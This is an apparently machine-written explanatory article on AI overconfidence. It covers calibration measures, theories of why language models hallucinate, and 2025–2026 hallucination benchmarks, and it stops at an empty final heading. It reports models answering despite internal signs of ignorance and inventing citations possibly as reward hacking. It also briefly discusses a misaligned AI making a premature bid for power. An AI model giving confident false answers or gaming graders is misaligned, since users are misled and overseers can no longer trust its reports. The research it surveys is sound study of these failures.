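# Overconfidence in AI systems: why they misjudge what they know and can do, and whether superintelligence would too

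## What calibration and overconfidence are

An AI system is overconfident when it rates its answers or its chances of success higher than its results justify. Most research on overconfidence concerns language models, the programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can state, in words or numbers, how sure they are of what they write. Many now also work as agents, writing software, searching the web or operating other programs over many steps with little supervision. An agent that overrates its chances starts jobs it cannot finish and presents faulty work as sound. The vocabulary for measuring overconfidence is older than these systems, and much of it comes from weather forecasting and psychology.

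Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Overconfidence means that stated confidence systematically exceeds actual success, and its simplest measure is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrowed this measure from psychology and applied it to eleven models. On average, the models were 88% confident in their favoured answers but right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

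### Scoring a forecast

An agent that states a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks and succeeds at six is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Subtracting the success rate from the average stated confidence is a crude test, though, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task equally often. If it states 90% on the kind where it succeeds 60% of the time, and 50% on the kind where it succeeds 80% of the time, its measured overconfidence is zero.

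Researchers therefore also score each forecast separately. The best-known score goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and take the average; lower is better. In the example each of the six successes adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the four failures adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is 0.33. Had the agent stated 60% every time, it would have scored 0.24 with exactly the same successes and failures. (Brier's own version runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures.)

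An agent gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of success, whatever that chance is. If the true chance is p and the agent states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The agent's statement affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. In the example, the first term is 0.24 and the second, for a stated 90%, is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.33. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one she gets by stating her real estimate, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse expected score.

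Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If we average the gaps without squaring them, the agent that succeeds at six tasks in ten scores 0.48 for an honest 60%, 0.42 for 90% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. A developer who trained a system on that score would be rewarding it for overclaiming. Brier worried that human forecasters might similarly end up "playing the system" instead of studying the weather.

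### Telling one case from another

The agent that states 60% on everything is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help in deciding which of the ten tasks to give it. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to what turns out right than to what turns out wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

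The usual summary measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting predictions into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct predictions. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. An ECE of zero is perfect. Because the differences are absolute, ECE cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

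Here are three agents that succeed at the same six tasks out of ten:

| What the agent states | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 60% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 94% on the six it completes, 84% on the four it fails | 30 points | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

The last agent has the worst ECE of the three, but it is the only one whose stated confidence separates the tasks it succeeds at from the tasks it fails. It is also easy to correct, because anyone with a record of its results could learn to read 94% as "will succeed" and 84% as "will fail". Correcting stated confidence with a rule learned from past results is called recalibration. It can't separate successes from failures for the agent that always states 60%, because that agent gives every task the same number. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic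 Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for a model that reviewed finished code. Rescaling the model's estimates cut its ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but its AUROC stayed at only 0.58, because rescaling that keeps the estimates in the same order doesn't change AUROC.

The same weakness lets a forecaster with no skill get a perfect ECE by stating the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) every time. ECE is therefore not a proper scoring rule in the sense above. The Brier score does penalize the lack of skill. In Brier's sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the actual forecaster, who could tell wet days from dry ones to some extent, scored a better 0.19.

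Discrimination matters most when a system is allowed to decline. Abstention means declining to answer or act, for example by saying "I don't know". It can be partial. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) includes replies in which a model says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway, so one reply can count as both an abstention and an attempted answer. When experimenters steered five models towards abstaining in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), four mostly stopped answering, while Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of cases but still attempted an answer in 60%.

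The better a system can pick out its own errors, the fewer correct answers it has to withhold to avoid them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC (a measure of this ability) of 0.71, close to the average they found in the literature. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the general trend probably does not.

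### What overconfidence is not

Overconfidence is different from ignorance. An agent that succeeds at one task in ten and states 10% confidence is as well calibrated as one that succeeds at nine in ten and states 90%. More knowledge therefore does not remove overconfidence by itself, because an agent's stated confidence can rise by as much as its success rate.

An agent that states 90% confidence should fail one time in ten, so a single failure is almost no evidence of overconfidence. Four failures in ten tasks are stronger evidence. If each task really had a 90% chance of success and the tasks were independent, four or more failures would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

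For AI risk, the most important distinction is between overconfidence and a willingness to take long shots. Someone who bets on a one-in-ten chance because it pays fifty to one may know the odds exactly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured confidence and risk-taking separately. It offered language models coding jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and asked each time for a probability of success as well as a decision. The decisions were roughly rational given the stated probabilities, but they turned out badly because those probabilities were too high. Without the stated probabilities, nobody could have told whether the models were overconfident or reckless, and the same will hold for any AI that tries something rash and fails.

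### Estimates too high and ranges too narrow

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean several things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguished three, using examples from a classroom quiz. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five of ten questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high relative to others, as when she believes she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that your beliefs are accurate. It shows most clearly when people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. The ranges they give are too narrow, and over many such questions they contain the true answer less than half the time.

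The most common kind of test asks for confidence on each item. This mixes up overestimation and overprecision, because being too sure that one got an item right is both. But a student can underestimate her score and still be overprecise, if she is far too sure that she did badly.

Small language models from 2024 and 2025 also gave ranges that were too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges on rough-estimate questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini aimed for 99% instead of 90%, the share of its ranges that contained the answer rose only from 63% to 64%.

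People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy show that a flawless reasoner with imperfect information would do the same. Suppose a student expected to score five on a test, actually scored two, and has only a vague sense of how it went. Her best estimate is somewhere in between, perhaps three and a half, which looks overconfident to an examiner who knows the score. Overestimation on tasks that researchers picked because they are hard is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the same amount of overestimation across an agent's ordinary work.

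A sceptic might argue that lack of information about a question's difficulty doesn't entirely explain language models' overconfidence, and one experiment supports this. Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was right to within a given number of years. On the hardest version, within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. The question included the required margin, so lack of information about difficulty is a poor explanation for this gap.

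### Four objects of confidence

An AI system can be confident about a fact, an answer it has already given, a task it has not yet begun, or a plan for the wider world. Being well calibrated about one of these does not guarantee being well calibrated about the others.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, worked on the first two and on a simple form of the third. Their largest models were well calibrated on factual questions when they chose among lettered options. The models had more trouble judging whether their own answers were true, because models tend to find their own answers plausible. The researchers then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This depends on self-knowledge, a system's ability to judge what it knows and can do. Models trained on trivia could partly tell which mathematics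 and coding questions they would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new subjects. Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea from predicting whether a model knows an answer to predicting whether it will succeed at a task, where a whole chain of edits, commands and tests has to come out right.

Each object of confidence requires different evidence. A finished answer can be inspected. Before a task begins, the system has only the task description and whatever it can tell about its own abilities. A plan for the wider world also depends on other people, who may notice and resist, so overplacement is possible too. Feedback on such a plan may arrive late or only once, and a single attempt gives no frequency to check a probability against.

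Experiments show that skill transfers badly even on the easier objects. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence before and after solving problems. In mathematics, seeing its own answer raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.79 and lowered ECE from 0.19 to 0.11, but on logic puzzles it raised ECE from 0.34 to 0.47. The benefits of training can also be narrow. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence in single answers, and its ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04. This training did not reliably help when a model had to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks together worked better, which suggests that the narrowness depends partly on what developers train for.

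A model's confidence may reflect a general sense of which questions are hard more than knowledge of its own abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve various problems. On factual questions, the replies mostly followed a shared scale of difficulty, and when two models disagreed, the more confident one was hardly more likely to do better. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question, and ignored the answer, reached a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. A general sense of difficulty can therefore produce good scores on a test, but it would be much less useful for judging a plan that nobody has tried.

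### The two questions

The larger worries about AI depend on such plans. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and a misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. One question is whether overconfidence fades as systems grow more capable, so that a superintelligence would be free of it. Some think so, because a clever enough system would correct its errors until no observer could predict their direction in advance, a condition known as epistemic efficiency. Another question is whether overconfidence could last long enough to lead a misaligned AI into a premature attempt, a bid for power made in the false belief that it is ready.

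## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

Whether a smarter system would still be overconfident depends partly on why current systems are. The most familiar example is hallucination, in which a language model states a falsehood as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

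At least three faults could lie behind a confident false answer. The model may lack the fact, it may fail to detect that it lacks the fact, or it may detect this and answer anyway. More training data or a web search can often supply a missing fact, so smarter systems should have fewer gaps, though some facts, such as some people's birthdays, aren't recorded anywhere. A model that doesn't detect its gaps needs better self-knowledge, which may not improve as fast as its knowledge of the world. If the model detects the gap and answers anyway, the remedy is to change what training rewards. Extra intelligence may not help in that case, and could even make the invented answers harder to spot.

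### How text prediction leads to errors

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which developers then turn into a useful assistant during post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should be expected to produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

Their proof compares producing statements with sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Build a sorting test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it would produce that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues show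 that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The term |V|/|E|, the ratio of possible right answers to possible wrong ones, is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts an error, its probability of producing that error is above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model gives roughly the right total probability to everything it rejects, so any probability missing from the valid statements must have gone to errors.

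Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as wrong, including the right one, which makes up half the test. With δ at zero, the lower bound on its error rate is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. When asked for the birthday, the model names a wrong date 364 times in 365, also about 99.7%.

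Calibration here refers to the probability that a model produces a statement, not the confidence it expresses in words. Suppose accepted statements make up 70% of the training text but 80% of the model's output, so δ is 0.1. Scaling down the probabilities of all those statements slightly would improve the model's predictions of the training text, which is what pretraining optimizes. If the model is flexible enough to allow this adjustment, pretraining should make it, so δ should be small.

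A base model can therefore be calibrated and still sound overconfident. It may give 3 March a probability of only 1 in 365, but if it produces that date, the reader sees a plain assertion. It also won't say "I don't know" every time it lacks a fact. The proof allows the training text to contain such admissions, but a calibrated base model makes them only about as often as the text does. A model that always admitted ignorance would make fewer errors, but it would be miscalibrated, with a large δ.

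For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

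The exact version of this bound subtracts δ and some corrections. The largest correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

### Assumptions and objections

The proof assumes error-free training text and questions drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Relaxing either assumption would probably make the errors worse. The bound for facts seen once also assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for much of what people ask about.

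The argument's most important limitation is that it covers only base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database with a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, return "I don't know" for everything else, and never hallucinate. The mathematics doesn't rule out post-training a language model to behave more like this.

Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data doesn't predict one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, invented references to books and articles. Publications tend to appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies, so few of them should count as seen once. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. This may well be because neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes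 hallucinations*, the version of their work that appeared in *Nature*.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for any model. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that each model is wrong about at least one question. It also invokes the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. These arguments establish that no system can answer everything correctly, but not that a system must be overconfident about what it doesn't know. The halting proof requires the model to answer yes or no, and the other proof counts any output except the defined truth as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

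Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that produces statements from outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone won't prevent this. They use an earlier and simpler version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, and assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for mathematics, where a model can derive a new statement from known ones and check it. Better reasoning should therefore reduce errors wherever reasoning can settle the question.

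Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more sweeping objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that the transformer, the design behind most language models, can only continue patterns of text and has no internal representation of what it doesn't know. If so, no reward could teach it when to abstain, and only an external fact-checker would help. They report that such a checker prevented all false answers in their experiments. This shows that a checker is enough to prevent false answers, but their argument requires showing that nothing else would work.

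Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, count against the objection. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the other 63.2%. When told to make its best guess, it answered nearly every question, but its accuracy rose only to 21.8%. That means it was right on roughly one in ten of the questions it had previously declined, compared with more than four in ten of those it had chosen to answer. The model therefore had at least some ability to detect gaps in its knowledge.

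### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach models to use this ability, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as an error. Suppose a model assigns its answer a 30% chance of being correct. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy, and it would be even if the chance were only 3%.

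Now suppose the instructions set a 75% confidence threshold for answering. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. At 30% confidence, a guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so abstaining is better. At 80% confidence, the expected score rises to 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so answering is better. For any threshold t, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t.

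Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

This kind of marking can make the less reliable model look better. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered almost every question and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Its accuracy was higher than GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, but it made more than three times as many errors. If each error subtracted one point, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

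Kalai and colleagues also tested whether such marking would discourage a developer from fixing the problem. They had four leading models from late 2025 and earlier answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This fix reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the instructions stated a penalty for errors, the fix raised every model's score.

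The experiment also suggests that guessing for marks is only part of the problem. Even when the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. They either overrated their answers or had a habit of answering that an instruction couldn't overcome. This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues' grading explanation, because a rule in the instructions is much weaker than the same rule applied throughout training.

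### Sounding like someone who knows

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, argue that language models hallucinate because they are trained to imitate human text. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a legal brief. Lawyers cite real cases and never write in a brief that they don't know the relevant law. When a model doesn't know the cases, it can therefore get closer to the text of a real brief by inventing plausible citations than by admitting ignorance, and training on text prediction reinforces the closer output.

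On this account, telling the model to say "I don't know" may not help much, because the model may produce the text of a lawyer who would admit ignorance if she didn't know the cases, but who does know them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that hallucinations reveal "both a limitation and a misalignment": the model lacks the precedents, and training has shaped it to sound like a confident lawyer, while the user wants a brief that will stand up in court. They don't claim that the model literally wants to imitate anyone, only that training reinforced this behaviour, by whatever internal mechanism. They still expect more reliable systems eventually.

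This is largely compatible with the theorem. A calibrated base model admits ignorance as often as its training text does, which for legal briefs is almost never. The two explanations differ more about what happens afterwards, and they lead to different predictions:

| | Grading rewards guessing | Text prediction reinforces imitation |
|---|---|---|
| When models should invent most | When errors cost no more than abstaining | When writers of that kind of text rarely admit ignorance |
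| Effect of asking for "I don't know" | Large, if the model has learned to respond to stated penalties | Small, because the model still writes as someone who knows |
| Effect of greater intelligence alone | Fewer gaps, but continued guessing in those that remain | Fewer gaps, but more convincing inventions in those that remain |
| What would fix it | Penalizing errors in the main benchmarks | Training that replaces the imitated behaviour |

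The evidence for the imitation account is mixed. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew, as the account would predict. However, the four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, so instructions do affect how models answer. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that later training could in theory remove hallucinations, but argue that training for user satisfaction has instead produced flattery while the hallucinations continued. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of SimpleQA, which suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic about post-training, at least for short factual questions.

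### How a model settles on answering or abstaining

Neither explanation settles whether a model that invents an answer has an internal sign that it should not. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in ten fairly small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) from five families, using three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included open questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

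Before writing its first word, a model scores every possible word (strictly, every token). Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

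The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The models tended to lean more towards abstaining when a question had no answer, but they often still answered.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They tuned the gates in two separate runs to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them all closed. They counted components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close as promoting answers, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open as promoting abstention. Together these made up a median of 5.2%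 of each network.

The components that promote answers tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a push towards answering builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third but also raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

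However, removing the components that promote answers mostly made the models answer more, when it should have made them abstain more. It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average. Besides pushing the models towards an answer, these components therefore seem to carry much of the information about whether a question has one.

In the most telling test, a small separate network used the circuit's activity to predict whether the model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the model's own margin, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models evidently contained useful information that they didn't use, which is good evidence that they sometimes answer despite signs that they shouldn't.

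The study by Nguyen and colleagues is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations, because it tested questions that have no answer rather than answerable questions that the model gets wrong. A model might recognize an open scientific question from its wording without knowing anything about its own memory. Even if a specially trained network can extract information from a model, the model may not be able to use that information unaided. Earlier studies that Nguyen and colleagues cite also traced some hallucinations to misfires in the circuits that recognize names, which looks more like a failure to detect a gap in knowledge. Models probably have both faults.

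### What training on human preferences did

Around the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback was a central part of post-training. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probabilities it assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. OpenAI's graphs, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that reinforcement learning made this match much worse.

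Some loss of calibration is likely even if the graders care only about correctness. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B a 40% chance. Training on text prediction rewards it for keeping those probabilities. If training instead gives it a point for each correct choice, always choosing A scores 0.6 on average, while choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the probability of choosing A towards 100%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the answer.

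Human preferences are another source of bias because, according to Mohsin and colleagues, reward models inherit annotators' preference for confident wording. A person comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject can immediately tell which sounds more confident, but has to check which is true. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) similarly describes reward models as imperfect proxies for truth, so training against them can favour answers that only sound plausible.

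Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to test this kind of explanation by asking open-weight models, saved at successive stages of training, 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Base models fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, and post-trained models at 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but reduced it in three of the four base models. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that text prediction alone produces fake citations, though base models may simply be less likely to follow the instruction and give any citations.

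Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the citations were real. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more, so a careless grader would have rewarded the fabrication. But before running the experiment, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Simply following a request for sources could explain the results just as well as a learned tendency to make answers look well supported. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether the fabrication changes with it.

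## Whether more capable models know better what they do not know

The best models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers to factual questions than those of a year earlier. A model can make fewer errors because it has learned more facts, or because it more often recognizes that it doesn't know the answer and declines to give one. Only the second is better self-knowledge, and we can't tell from a falling error count which has happened.

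### Reading a hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that helps to separate them. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search, and may decline to answer.

The test yields three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores questions the model declines. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

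About a quarter of the answers given by Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, were wrong, even though its hallucination rate was 72.6%. The rate applies only to the questions it did not get right, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it got 67.2% right. Applying the rate to the other 32.8% gives 23.8 wrong answers per hundred questions, of which Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4.

Companies also use the same name for different measures. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of its current GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day. Fortune found the change in archived copies (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026). The same model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, but OpenAI used its own test, so its figures aren't comparable with that one.

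The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model learns the answer to a question it used to decline, it makes no new errors, but its existing errors become a larger share of the questions it did not get right. This explains part of the rise in Fable 5.1's rate. Its predecessor, Fable 5, got 65.4% right with a rate of 63.6%, or 22.0 wrong answers per hundred questions. If Fable 5.1 had made the same number of errors, its greater accuracy alone would have raised the rate to 67.1%. The rest of the rise came from extra wrong answers. Fable 5.1 gained 1.8 right answers and 1.8 wrong ones per hundred questions, so its net score did not change.

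### The first year of results

When Artificial Analysis released its *AA-Omniscience* test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at under 30%. The rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high, although both were among the most accurate models. Size didn't help much either. Larger models knew more, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family because it guessed less.

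In October 2026 the company cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that models had come to answer too easily. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on this harder version, with 79% right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 57%, though rounding in the published figures could move that by six points either way. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%.

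| Model | Questions right | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 50% | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (revised test) | at most about 66% | 4% | 4 or fewer |

Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, half as many as Fable 5.1, and most of that improvement came from greater knowledge. It did not answer 21 questions per hundred correctly. If it had guessed on those as readily as Fable 5.1 did, it would have given about 15 wrong answers. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for roughly nine of the 12 fewer errors, and declining more often accounts for the other three. The two models took different versions of the test, but the later version is harder,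 so this comparison probably understates the gain in knowledge.

This helps anyone who uses the model to look things up, but it is weaker evidence that the model knows what it doesn't know. On questions it can't answer correctly, Anthropic's most knowledgeable model still gives a wrong answer more often than not.

### Equal ability, unequal guessing

Self-knowledge does not simply grow with capability, since equally capable models can guess at very different rates. In September 2026, three models from different companies scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's overall index of ability: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026; Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Their hallucination rates were 51%, 73% and 4%.

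Argon's 4% comes from the revised test, but this probably matters little, because the removed questions were mostly ones that models got right, which never counted toward the hallucination rate. The index of ability also includes hallucination. Under the current weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a 47-point gap in the hallucination rate makes a difference of about 2.4 points on the index, so without those points Argon would have scored slightly below GPT-6 Astra. Still, a two-point difference in ability can't explain a twelvefold difference in guessing.

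Comparing successive models from one company is more revealing. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower. Yet the two models knew about the same amount, with Artificial Analysis measuring their accuracy at 56% and 55%.

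Per hundred questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 16 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and only one fewer right answer. Declining 17 more questions at random would have lost about ten right answers, so the newer model was evidently declining questions it was likely to get wrong. The simplest explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro, or a model very close to it, could already tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones but gave both. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have learned some new facts that made up for right answers it now withheld.

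OpenAI similarly reduced the hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. But the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose to 50% because the model answered more often when unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. These opposite changes seem to result from what each developer chose to reward rather than from growing intelligence.

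When Artificial Analysis launched the revised version of the test, it checked 86 models for signs that developers had trained them on the published questions. Scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and averaged 0.2 points higher on the private ones.

### Declining without self-knowledge

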